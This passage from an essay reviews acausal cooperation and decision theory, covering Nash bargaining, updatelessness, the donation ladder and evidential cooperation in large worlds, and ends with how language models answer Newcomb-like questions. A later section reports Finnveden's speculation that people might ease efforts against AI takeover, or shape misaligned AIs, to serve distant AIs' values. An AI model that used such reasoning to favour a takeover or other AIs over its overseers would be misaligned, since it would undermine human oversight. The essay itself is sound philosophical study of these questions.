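Treutlein concludes that agents should choose an outcome directly, as if they had bargained over it, and derive the weights afterwards. No actual bargaining takes place. He hopes that a well-known solution to bargaining problems will stand out to agents everywhere, and he favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over a "disagreement point", the outcome if there is no deal. A theorem by Terje Lensberg shows that it is the only solution with four properties:

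- It is Pareto optimal.
- It doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities.
- It doesn't depend on how one labels the players.
- If some of the players accept their shares and the rest renegotiate, the rest arrive at the same shares as before.

Its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain she could possibly have made. If the disagreement point is that everyone keeps her own cakes, the two solutions give these gains:

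| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 1.83 | 3.67 | 0.92 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 1.79 | 2.30 | 1.28 |

The Nash solution is a version of equal gains. It always maximises a weighted sum in which each player's weight is inversely proportional to her gain. Here the weights are 2, 1 and 4, and each player's gain multiplied by her weight is 3.67.

Different ways of sharing the work can lead to the same outcome, and the players might not choose matching ones. Treutlein proves that if utilities divide into local parts, any combination of these choices is still Pareto optimal, though it can leave someone worse off than with no deal. If the set of possible outcomes is strictly convex, so that its boundary has no flat stretches, each player has only one way to do her part. He therefore doesn't expect mismatched choices to be a big problem in practice.

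He then adds private information. Each agent has a type, which consists of its values and its options. The agents start with the same probabilities for how types are distributed, and each updates on its own type. If there are many agents, what an agent of type t expects to receive is approximately proportional to

Σ P(another agent is of type t′, given that I am of type t) × (what an agent of type t′ does for type t),

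where the sum runs over all types t′. Treutlein weights each type in the Nash solution by its prior probability, following Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, so that splitting a type into two identical ones makes no difference. In one example three quarters of the agents are of one type and a quarter of another. Without a deal they expect 0.75 and 0.25, and under the Nash solution about 0.92 and 0.39, so the rarer type gains proportionally more.

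Treutlein also asks whether evidential reasoners could consistently hold beliefs that support such a deal. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of shared beliefs about how everyone's acts go together, under which every act that an agent might take has the highest expected value for that agent conditional on taking it. For utilities that divide into local parts, he proves that:

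- If the agents' acts are independent of one another, the only equilibria are those in which each agent does what is best for its own values.
- Any combination of acts that every type finds at least as good as such an outcome is a dependency equilibrium.
- The Nash bargaining solution is therefore one too, if the disagreement point is that everyone pursues its own values.

The proof of the second result constructs beliefs under which an agent who does her part becomes almost certain that the others will do theirs, while an agent who does anything else expects them to pursue their own values. This shows that such beliefs are coherent, but not that anyone has reason to hold them. The same theorem supports very lopsided deals, as long as nobody does worse than they would with no deal. Treutlein shows that an outcome based on threats can also be a dependency equilibrium. In his example, one player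 gets 2.5 when she would have got 3 if neither player had made threats. He accepts that dependency equilibrium does little to narrow down what agents should believe.

The Nash solution can also fail the earlier test of coalitional stability. Treutlein describes three players who each get 3 without a deal. The Nash solution gives them about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The third player gains the most although she can do very little for the others. To avoid this, Treutlein suggests setting the disagreement point at what each player could get alone if the others cooperated efficiently in groups of their own and, within that limit, responded in the way that was worst for her.

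### Agents who prefer a different standard

The case for a shared standard works only if A's adopting it is evidence that B does too. Oesterheld sees a problem with this for range normalisation. If you accept it because you know it benefits you, your choice is weak evidence that agents who know it harms them will accept it too. You could hope that they will compromise in some other way that still helps you, but his warning about rules that exclude others also applies here.

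If an agent is worse off when everyone adopts the standard than when nobody does, EDT implies that she should refuse it. Even if her choice is perfectly correlated with everyone else's, she learns by refusing that nobody adopts the standard, which is the outcome she prefers. The millionaire therefore has no evidential reason to count the beggar's wishes equally. An impartial standard can work only among agents who all expect to gain from it, so A still has to consider B's options to find out whether B is one of them.

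Most disagreements will probably be less stark, with everyone gaining from several standards but preferring different ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reasoners like A and B find impartiality convincing in itself. If they do, each adopts a given standard with probability 0.8, whoever it favours. If they don't, an agent adopts it with probability 0.7 if it suits that agent better than the alternatives and 0.1 otherwise. Their influence on each other is then:

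| | A's influence on B | B's influence on A |
|---|---|---|
| **The standard favours neither** | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| **The standard favours A over B** | 0.09 | 0.07 |

As in the gallery example, A would probably have adopted a standard that favours her anyway, so her choice is weak evidence about B's. An agent's choice of standard is therefore good evidence about the agents it favours less only if she would also have chosen it in their position. Calling the standard impartial doesn't change her reasons for choosing it. The problem is worse if DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, because agents who share values will often prefer the same standard.

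The players in the cake example can't easily be sure why they prefer one solution. Player 2 does much better under the Nash solution than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so if she finds Lensberg's four properties compelling, she has grounds to suspect that self-interest is influencing her. Player 3 has the opposite interest. Player 1 gets almost the same from both, so her choice would be the best evidence of which is more convincing. The players don't have to agree completely to benefit. If player 3 did her part in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution while the other two did their parts in the Nash solution, all three could still gain, by about 1.83, 2.30 and 1.26. Treutlein leaves open how much agents would lose from such disagreements in general.

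His own argument for the Nash solution is that agents who look for a simple solution with plausible properties will tend to find it first. He notes that Google Scholar returns more than ten times as many papers on it as on its rival, but concedes that this may be partly because Nash was famous and published first. He calls the step from "I look for plausible axioms" to "the others find the same ones" a judgement of psychological plausibility. One of his open problems is whether anyone can rigorously justify the belief that others will choose the Nash solution if you do.

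Kant's test for maxims faces a similar difficulty, because one act can fall under many maxims. Someone who breaks a promise could describe her maxim as "break promises when it is convenient", or add so many details of her own situation that nobody else would act on it. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that Kant's rule is useless without an account of which descriptions are relevant. A common reply is that the maxim is the principle on which the person really acts, not any description that fits. This is very similar to Oesterheld's view that an act is evidence only about agents who share the reasons for it. Both views require people to know their own motives.

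But a Kantian who finds the right maxim has a duty to act on it even if everyone else ignores it, whereas an evidential reasoner needs her choice to be evidence that others will act on it too. Kant argues that a prosperous man who would rather not help people in need can't will a world in which nobody helps, because he might need help himself one day. The millionaire could give the same argument for helping the beggar if she didn't know how her life would turn out. If she is certain she will never need the beggar's help, EDT gives her no reason to offer hers.

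## Choosing a policy before knowing one's position

A third way to deal with agents having different options is for each agent to decide as if she did not yet know her position. She chooses a policy, which is a rule for every position she might be in, and then carries out the part that applies to her. The millionaire, for example, might have wanted a rule of mutual help before she knew whether she would be rich or poor.

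If A and B choose a policy before knowing their positions, they have the same options. If A can fund art or keep her money, and B can make medicines or paints, there are four possible policies, each covering both positions. One is "with A's money, fund art; with B's factory, make medicines". Either agent can choose any of the four, although each will carry out only the part for their own position. Nobody has to work out which of B's acts corresponds to A funding art, because the policy specifies both acts.

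Not knowing one's position also makes it harder to tailor a rule to oneself. Dennis would have had no reason to exempt people called Dennis if he hadn't known his own name.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard illustration is *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

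Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, though, being someone who pays was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, because they decide using their current knowledge that the coin came up tails. An updateless agent pays, because she compares the rules "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails" using the probabilities she had before the toss.

An agent who chooses her policy in advance still responds to information. In Oesterheld's example, she bites into an apple that tastes foul and throws it away, because that is what she would have planned to do. Her choices differ from an updating agent's only when her response to one piece of news affects what she could have expected if the news had been different.

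An agent who chooses among policies can always pick the one that an updating agent would follow, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out, but an updating agent can't always follow the policy that the first agent would choose. The updateless agent therefore does at least as well in expected value, as calculated before either agent receives new information. Critics doubt that this is the right measure.

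A rule that covers every case isn't enough if the agent chooses it knowing which case she is in. Someone who already knows that the coin came up tails can plan for both outcomes and still refuse to pay, because she gives heads no weight. For this reason, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* prefers the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

### Two numbered copies

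Ignorance of one's position isn't enough either, unless the agent chooses the full rule. In the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent looked for the best output for the input she had received, much as FDT does. Dai later found a case that this method can't handle.

Someone has just copied you and numbered the two copies 1 and 2. Each copy goes left or right without talking to the other. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

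Suppose your number is 1, and you consider what follows if your function returns "left" for the input 1. If it also returns "left" for the input 2, then by symmetry you would both go right if you went right, so you expect nothing either way. If it instead returns "right" for the input 2, you expect $10 whichever way you go, so you may as well take the first option on the list, which is "left". The other copy reasons the same way and also goes left, so neither of you gets anything.

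The repaired version of UDT compares complete mappings from numbers to choices:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $0 |
| Left | Right | $10 |
| Right | Left | $10 |
| Right | Right | $0 |

Both copies run the same procedure and break ties the same way, so they settle on the same winning row. Each then looks up her own number. They do different things by following the same rule, which is what A and B need to do.

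The copies agree easily because they like both winning rows equally. Suppose instead that the one who goes left gets $12 and the other gets $8 when they choose differently. Before they know their numbers, each expects $10 from either row, so each would accept any way of breaking the tie. If they learn their numbers before choosing a row, copy 1 prefers the row that sends her left and copy 2 prefers the other. If each follows the row she prefers, both go left and get nothing.

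### The donation ladder

The positions in Oesterheld's donation ladder are much more unequal. Each player on a long list can cooperate, which gives the next player $5, or defect and get $2 herself. The first player has no one before her to give her money, and the last player's gift reaches no one. The players all decide in similar ways, and none of them knows her position on the list.

Cooperation is easy to justify here because a player almost certainly has someone before her who knows as little as she does. If their choices are perfectly correlated, she can expect about $5 if she cooperates and $2 if she defects. If the correlation is weaker, cooperating is still better for her as long as her influence on the player before her is more than 0.4.

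Now suppose the players learn their places. No. 1 has no one before her to influence, so she keeps her $2. No. 2 can work out that No. 1 will give her nothing whatever she does, so she keeps her $2 as well. No. 3 knows that No. 2 will reason this way, and so on down the list. No. 42 is in almost the same situation as No. 41 and might have expected that they would choose alike. She defects only because she has thought through what the 41 players before her will do. Similar reasoning, working backwards from the last round, leads standard game theory to recommend defecting throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length.

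Oesterheld suggests that players far down the list might do better by not thinking about the chain. If No. 42 assumes that her predecessor's situation is like hers, and players with similar numbers do the same, they can keep cooperating. But No. 1 can hardly avoid noticing that she is first, and the next few players will find it hard to ignore what follows from that.

An updateless policy is more reliable because it prevents the first defection. With 100 players who all adopt the same rule, the results are:

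| Rule | No. 1 | No. 2 | Nos. 3–99 | No. 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |
| Cooperate unless you are first | $2 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $4.92 |
| Always cooperate | $0 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $4.95 |
| Cooperate unless you are last | $0 | $5 | $5 | $7 | $4.97 |

No. 1 cooperates because the rule requires it, although she gets nothing when she could have had $2. No. 2 can count on her, so the defection never starts. The best rule lets the last player keep her $2, since nobody would receive her gift. It makes no such exception for No. 1, because keeping her $2 would cost No. 2 $5.

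Players who don't know their positions face the same options, but they may still choose differently. If adopting the rule raises the probability that a player's predecessor adopts it by less than 0.4, she is better off not adopting it, even before she knows her position. Oesterheld also describes a branching version, in which each player can earn $5 for herself or give $2 to each of at least three players further down. If the gifts total $6, the increase in probability has to be more than five sixths for the rule to benefit her.

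Finnveden argued that help comes back to an EDT agent only if the chain of agents forms a loop or goes on forever. The ladder is a finite line, but its players can still cooperate because, before they know their positions, each gives some weight to every position.

### Strong and weak civilisations

No player on the ladder can repay the one who helps her. Oesterheld credits Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) with the point that such cooperation doesn't require anyone to return a favour. Drescher calls this kind of cooperation "subjunctive reciprocity" and uses it to justify much behaviour that looks altruistic. As in the circle of Alice, Bob and Carol, the people you help can be different from the people your choice is evidence about.

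Oesterheld applies this to civilisations that developed at different times and hid themselves, so that none knows which is the strongest. One of them finds a primitive civilisation that hasn't harnessed its star's energy and still suffers from diseases the visitors could cure at once. The visitors' leader has advisers who recommend destroying it and taking its resources. If civilisations decide in similar enough ways, she has a reason to refuse, because refusing is evidence that a stronger civilisation would spare hers.

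The strength of a leader's acausal reason for mercy depends on how likely her civilisation is to meet a stronger one. Suppose the resources are worth 1 to her, being spared is worth 20, and her influence on a stronger civilisation is 0.2. If p is her probability that such a civilisation will find hers, mercy is better when 0.2 × 20 × p > 1, or p > 0.25. A leader who learns that her civilisation is the strongest is in No. 1's place, and has no acausal reason for mercy unless she is updateless or has already committed herself to it. Oesterheld suggests that this may be one reason for civilisations to stay hidden, since if they all advertised their strength, the strongest would discover that it had nothing to fear.

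Agents may also be able to help in only one direction because they care about different things. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who believes that ordinary computation can't produce consciousness and therefore doesn't care what happens in universes that a computer could simulate. The inhabitants of those universes can do nothing for him, but they may care about his universe, and he has found easy ways to serve their values in it. Oesterheld thinks he should, because doing so makes it more likely that other agents, including some he can't help, will serve his values. Similarly, a person who cares only about her present experiences could be kind to her future self, as evidence that her past self was kind to her.

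By the same reasoning, A could fund art for the sake of agents who will never make medicines. She would still need reason to think that her choice is linked to the choices of agents who can make medicines.

### A rule that leads to a known loss

In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents who decide alike are about to share a remote-controlled cake maker. One values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow each will receive two buttons and may press only one. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second button sends 20% more to the other agent. The machine makes only one flavour, and today neither agent knows which.

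If the first button delivers one cake and both flavours are equally likely, the strawberry lover can expect:

| Rule for both agents | If it makes strawberry | If it makes vanilla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send cake to yourself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Send cake to the other agent | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Send cake to whoever likes the flavour more | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

The vanilla lover's averages are the same, so today both prefer the last rule, which an equally weighted compromise utility function also implies. Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The rule now requires the strawberry lover to send her cake away and get nothing, although she would be certain to get a cake if she pressed the other button. If the two had waited until now to make a deal, a natural deal would have been for each to send cake to the other, which would be worth 1.2 to the strawberry lover.

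An updateless agent follows the rule, but an EDT agent who updates on the flavour breaks it, even if her choice is perfectly correlated with the other agent's, because she gets nothing if both follow it. Oesterheld concludes that agents should bind themselves before they learn such things, and warns that for an agent who hasn't done so, even investigating whether a compromise is beneficial can be harmful. He doubts that the weights in ECL would shift much in practice. To find out that the compromise had left you worse off, you would need broad and reliable knowledge of what agents throughout the universe can do for one another.

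### What a precommitment covers

The usual argument for keeping to such a rule is that you would have committed to it beforehand if you could have. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* illustrates this with blackmail. Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Omega loses something by making the threat, so it threatens only people it predicts will pay. If you can commit beforehand not to pay, you should, because then Omega won't threaten you. You could make one general commitment now, to do whatever you would have committed to do, instead of a separate commitment for every such case.

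Even a CDT agent has reason to make a general commitment, but hers covers fewer agents. Suppose Omega will copy you tonight and have you play the donation game against the copies tomorrow. Today, you can cause every player to cooperate by training yourself to cooperate, for example through self-hypnosis, because the copies will inherit the training. Once the copies exist, you can't affect what they do. Oesterheld concludes that a CDT agent's commitment doesn't extend to agents elsewhere in the universe, since their resemblance to her doesn't come from anything she will do. He makes a partial exception for the branches of the many-worlds interpretation, because some of the agents in them will descend from her present self.

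CDT's advice also depends on when the agent imagines choosing. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which committing to one box at any time after the agent's birth has no causal effect on the predictor. CDT therefore still recommends taking both boxes. It recommends taking one only if she imagines choosing before her birth, when she could have altered the genes that determine what she will do.

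An EDT agent's commitment can cover more cases, because it can be evidence about agents she doesn't affect. Oesterheld would commit to paying in the counterfactual mugging as long as he didn't know how the coin had landed, even if Omega had based its prediction on a past version of him. He adds that someone who had always reasoned correctly about such commitments would already be updateless, and would pay even if they had never considered this problem.

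In online comments, DiGiovanni objects to extending the argument to cases where nobody could have responded to the commitment. Agents may well prosper if others treat them better after observing what they are like, but it doesn't follow that unobserved agents prosper by doing what would have helped them if they had been observed. Someone who finds herself facing a counterfactual mugging, with no earlier chance to commit, loses $100 by paying. B will never observe A, so A can't justify her gift on the grounds that reliability earns other people's trust.

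### Someone who was never ignorant

DiGiovanni develops this view in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), where he defends EDT agents who choose by their current beliefs. Much of the case against such agents rests on a series of bets. Experimenters toss a fair coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and at each waking she can't tell whether she has woken before. They offer her one bet on Sunday and another at each waking. The stakes could be:

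| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunday bet** | +$17 | −$14 |
| **Bet at each waking** | −$19 | +$6 |
| **Total if she takes every bet** | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average. When she wakes, she may conclude that tails is twice as likely as heads, because tails leads to twice as many wakings. As an EDT agent, she also counts the $6 twice, since she will accept at both wakings or at neither. The second bet then seems worth ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12, or about $1.67. She takes it and ends up $2 poorer however the coin landed. An updateless agent would see on Sunday that taking every bet is bound to lose money.

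DiGiovanni replies that Beauty can see this too. If she can commit on Sunday, EDT recommends committing to take only the first bet, because committing is one of her available acts. If she can't, she faces a single decision when she wakes, and the bet is a good one by her own beliefs. He treats the counterfactual mugging the same way. Someone who can commit before the toss should do so, but someone "born into" the problem shouldn't pay. He says the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", and he sees no reason to keep giving it weight. He concedes that he can't refute someone who regards following the best earlier policy as a basic principle.

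On this view, No. 1 should defect if she has always known that she was first. A is in a similar position. She has never been unsure whether she was a donor who hates suffering or a factory owner who loves art, so she never had a chance to choose a rule for both.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) defends a principle that would remove this difference. Under this principle, how a decision problem came about is irrelevant to what one should do in it. Suppose Beauty also forgets everything that happened before Monday. Armstrong thinks it would be odd for her to pay to get those memories back before deciding, since her options and their consequences are the same either way. If an agent's history doesn't matter, an agent who was never ignorant of its position should act like one who chose the rule in ignorance.

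DiGiovanni could answer that a commitment is more than history, because it takes away an option. That seems right if the commitment binds her, for instance if she has left the money with someone else. It is less convincing if she only remembers making a resolution, which she could still break.

### Which ignorance to choose from

An agent who becomes updateless has to decide which of her past or present beliefs to use as her prior. DiGiovanni thinks she should use the beliefs she has when she makes the change, which would be too late for No. 1 if she already knew her position. In a comment under his post, Wei Dai suggests that she could go further back. She might reason that she would have become updateless at fifteen if she had known about the idea, that her not knowing was only an accident, and that she can correct for it by acting on the beliefs she had then. Dai doesn't see what would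 stop her, and thinks it is an open question which prior she should use. Another reader asks whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have such power over their decisions.

DiGiovanni thinks the agent has no mistake to correct, because she no longer has the point of view of the earlier or imaginary self who might have wanted her to act differently. He also doubts that returning to that point of view would let her cooperate with agents who once shared it, since their decisions may now correlate much less with hers. The ladder partly supports this doubt, because No. 50 gains if everyone agrees to disregard their places and No. 1 only loses. No. 50's willingness to do so is therefore weak evidence that No. 1 will.

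The agents also need similar priors. In the cake example, the strawberry lover prefers the third rule to the second only if she gives strawberry a probability above 0.375. If she starts out 80% confident that the machine makes vanilla, she expects 1.44 from the second rule and only 0.88 from the third, while a partner who starts with even odds would still choose the third.

The earlier the prior A and B plan from, the more likely they are to share it, but the less information they have to plan with. A prior early enough to give A a real chance of being in B's position must also leave open what she will value. She would then have to weigh the relief of suffering against art without favouring either, which brings back the problem of finding a common scale. She could instead keep her values fixed and disregard only what she knows about her options, as the cake lovers do. But then she and B would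 rank the rules differently, and they would need a rule that both expect to gain from.

An early prior may even leave out possibilities that turn out to matter. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that agents who become aware of a new possibility should revise their prior to include it, then use the revised prior to reconsider their plan. This makes sense when the original plan rested on an oversight, but agents need a way to tell an oversight from the ordinary news they meant to disregard. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes the underlying trade-off in whether to let a future act depend on a piece of information. If No. 1's choice can depend on her place, the defection starts again, but if it can't depend on anything she learns, she may carry out a plan she would never have made had she understood her situation.

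### Linkings between unlike agents

Armstrong's own theory, anthropic decision theory (ADT), relies on beliefs about how the agents' decisions are linked. He imagines a magical brand that compels its bearer to cooperate with every other bearer. CDT gives an agent no reason to accept the brand, but a common ancestor of all the agents would have wanted each of them to have it. Since no such brands exist, he looks for something else that could produce the same cooperation.

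He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents might reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because two players who believe it both cooperate. If they instead believe "we will choose differently", they both defect, so that linking is not self-confirming. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking.

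Armstrong's main example of unlike agents involves only a small difference in taste. Beauty can buy a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and all the money goes to a single cause. At a price of £x, the cause gains ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x on average, which is positive if x is below about 67p. Now suppose that at each waking she has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because of its colour. "We will decide alike" is still self-confirming at prices below 67p or above 72p. Between those prices it isn't, because if Beauty believed it, she would buy only if she liked the colour. Armstrong says neither Beauty buys in that range, so they do decide alike, but only because they don't assume they will.

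The definition doesn't require the linked acts to be the same, so it can also apply to A and B. If both believe the linking "A funds art if and only if B makes medicines" and both gain from the exchange, A funds art and B makes medicines, so the linking comes true. If they instead believed "A funds art if and only if B makes paints", A would keep her money in the hope of getting medicines, and B would make paints in the hope of getting a gift, so the linking would be false. This gives A a reason to translate "fund art" as "make medicines" rather than "make paints", which FDT couldn't do.

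However, too many linkings pass the test. In the earlier joint plan, A lost 10 by making the gift and B gained 40, while B lost 2 and A gained 3 for each day of medicines. A linking between the gift and any number of days from four to nineteen is self-confirming, and the agents would have to settle on the same number. Armstrong recognises that agents who aren't identical may disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns a decision into a negotiation. He sets this problem aside by assuming they have a single agreed method of division, and for this reason he doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory.

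A also needs a reason to think B has adopted a linking at all. Armstrong suggests that CDT itself amounts to accepting one, roughly that the other agent will maximise utility as if the two decisions were independent. This linking is self-confirming too, because if A and B both believe it, each pursues its own values and both turn out to be right. ADT agents avoid this outcome only with partners willing to adopt a better linking, and A can't check whether B is one of them. A and B could only have linkings that are likely, rather than certain, to hold, and Armstrong leaves those for later work.

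## A hard case: human choices and the choices of distant AI systems

A and B had different options but similar power. The most unequal case in the literature pairs people deciding how to build AI with AI systems elsewhere that already control great resources. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, is mainly interested in misaligned AIs, whose values are very different from those their species intended. If a distant species succeeds in giving an AI its own values, he counts the AI with the species, since helping one is the same as helping the other. He describes the subject as speculative and isn't particularly confident in any single claim.

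### What each side could offer

A distant AI could spend some of its resources on things that people value. It could also spare the civilisation that built it, for example by leaving its makers a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing them. It would have an acausal reason to spare them only if agents far away care more about the survival of such civilisations than about other uses of the same resources.

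People can't send anything to a distant AI, so they can promote its values only through the AI they build here. They might work a little less hard to prevent an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI that seized power would pursue values that many distant AIs might share. Or they might change how they build AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it is more likely to serve values that distant AIs approve of. Finnveden thinks the first option matters little. He calls the second "very gnarly", because it is hard to tell which changes would do good and which would do harm.

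None of the AI's options clearly corresponds to either of these. Suppose a laboratory adopts a training method that makes any misaligned AI less spiteful. The most literal counterpart is for the distant AI to take the same care with its own successors, but that may do nothing for human values. The AI could instead devote to human values the same share of its resources as the laboratory spent of its budget, but that share might be a few dollars' worth of effort for the laboratory and several stars for the AI. The laboratory is also taking a precaution that matters only if something goes wrong, whereas the AI knows what resources it has and how much of them a gift would use. The two choices are most alike if each side is deciding whether to help distant agents with other values at all.

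People may have more leverage than their weakness suggests. If alignment fails, most of what was at stake for human values is already lost, so people give up little by influencing which misaligned AI takes over. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of failing, and a change in training would make the resulting AI 10% more useful for distant AIs' values. Suppose the change also takes effort away from alignment, raising the chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points. People then give up 0.1% of the value of the resources within their reach, and distant AIs gain 2% of the value of a similar amount. The gain is 20 times the loss, so people's leverage is 20.

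That assumes people know which change to make. If they have a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, their leverage is only 4. Such mistakes wouldn't necessarily even out across a large universe. A reader commenting on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* points out that agents who reason alike tend to be biased in the same direction, and that the difficulty of aligning AI is also correlated across the universe.

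### Whether human choices are evidence about AIs

Finnveden thinks human choices are more likely to be evidence about the choices of evolved aliens than about those of misaligned AIs. AIs probably differ more from humans in both their minds and the decisions they face. He is uncertain whether ECL gives people any reason to care about distant AIs' values.

The main argument for a correlation is that the case for ECL is much the same whatever one's values are. Finnveden makes this argument about people who focus on creating good futures and people who focus on preventing bad ones, and says that similar considerations apply to AI. But he adds that an agent learns how others in general respond to the case for ECL mostly by watching them. Its own choice may therefore be evidence mainly about agents who are especially like it, and having the same values may be part of being like it. Weighing both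 arguments, he feels that a person's choice is at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share hers. For AIs, he would be surprised if ECL implied that people should give a random AI's values more than half as much weight as their own.

An agent could still have more influence on the average AI than on the average human. Finnveden considers someone who accepts EDT and believes that many AIs do too, but that almost nobody does in civilisations that haven't yet built human-level AI. Suppose 1% of people and 50% of AIs reason evidentially, and only they can influence one another. Let their influence be 0.4 on evidential reasoners of their own kind and 0.1 on those of the other kind. Their average influence is then:

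| | On people | On AIs | Influence on the other kind, relative to own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential person** | 0.004 | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| **Evidential AI** | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 |

The person has more than twelve times as much influence on the average AI as on the average person. But the AI has far less influence on the average person than on the average AI, since hardly any of the people it might influence reason evidentially. Multiplying the person's ratio by the AI's gives 1/16, the square of 0.1/0.4. The shares of evidential reasoners cancel, so the product would be the same whatever they were.

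If the people all share one set of values and the AIs all share another, an exchange is therefore possible only if the product of the two sides' leverages is more than 16. An AI that can give human values one unit for each unit it gives up has a leverage of 1. An exchange with it is possible if people's leverage is 20, but not if uncertainty about what helps reduces that to 4. The AI's leverage would be higher if its last few stars added little to its own goals. In reality, the AIs would also have different values from one another, and people would have to guess which values to serve.

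Finnveden doesn't think ECL should make people much less concerned about AI takeover. He thinks ECL is unlikely to make work against misalignment less than half as useful as it seemed before. The AI that takes over might not care about distant places or have any sympathy for ECL, in which case letting it win would not benefit the agents people hope to cooperate with.

ECL could also make people less worried about extinction from other causes, since aliens would settle some of the space that humans left empty. Finnveden roughly estimates that if humans went extinct, aliens would never settle about a third of the space that humans could have reached first. He thinks there is perhaps a one-third chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth, which reduces the expected share left empty to about 10%. So if someone went from caring nothing for alien values to caring about them as much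 as her own, preventing such extinction would be at most ten times less valuable to her. He expects the actual effect to be much smaller, because ECL doesn't recommend caring that much about aliens. The two adjustments also partly cancel out, since AI takeover and other causes of extinction are the main priorities competing for the same effort.

### AI as a way to help other civilisations

In the main numerical estimate, Finnveden treats AI as a means of helping other civilisations, not as a partner in an exchange. People could try to make a misaligned AI behave better towards aliens, whether it meets them in space or only infers that they exist. For example, people could avoid giving it spiteful values, or keep it from making rash early commitments to gain a bargaining advantage. Finnveden suspects that ECL makes such work 1.5 to 10 times as important as it would otherwise be.

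In the earlier formula, f was how much people already value benefits to a random civilisation, and r was their relative influence on civilisations that don't share their values. ECL multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by

1 + r × (1 − f) / f.

To estimate f, Finnveden gives himself a one-in-three chance of ending up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, and guesses that a third of evolved civilisations would share them. Otherwise he expects to have complex values and to care about benefits to other civilisations 10% as much as benefits to his own. Averaging the two gives his figure of about 0.18. He feels "pretty clueless" about his figure of one third for r. Other values of f and r would give the ends of his range:

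| f | r | Multiplier | Resulting weight on a random civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.18 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.18 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.036 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.36 |

The multiplier is highest for people who cared very little about aliens to begin with, so a high multiplier doesn't mean that someone should care a great deal about them.

Finnveden calls the assumption that other civilisations face a similar choice "a bit shaky". The calculation leaves out civilisations that care only about their own surroundings and civilisations controlled by misaligned AIs, the latter on the assumption that people's choices have no relevant correlation with those AIs' choices. The range of 1.5 to 10 therefore doesn't depend on any resemblance between human and AI reasoning.

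He thinks including misaligned AIs would at most double the value of the work. He doesn't expect them to control many more civilisations than evolved species do, and he thinks the case for cooperating with them is weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved species, though he says he might find the two equally strong on reflection. The estimate would also leave out most of what matters if the work mainly affected beings that are neither evolved species nor their misaligned AIs.

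### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

Researchers can't question a distant AI, but they have questioned existing language models. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues created a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents do. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers and 130 more about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

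*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that, in the 2024 study, models were more likely to take one box if they were better at reasoning about decision theory, and also if they were more capable in general. Models have since come close to a perfect score on the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right, where random guessing would get 40%. This score measures whether a model can work out what follows in such situations, which it could do perfectly while preferring any of the decision theories.

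*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, were asked for their "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem. All seven chose one box. People agree much less. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 39% chose both boxes, and large surveys of other people tend to split almost evenly. Six of the models also said they would smoke in the smoking-lesion problem, while the seventh declined to give a personal answer. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, though defenders of EDT can reach the same answers.

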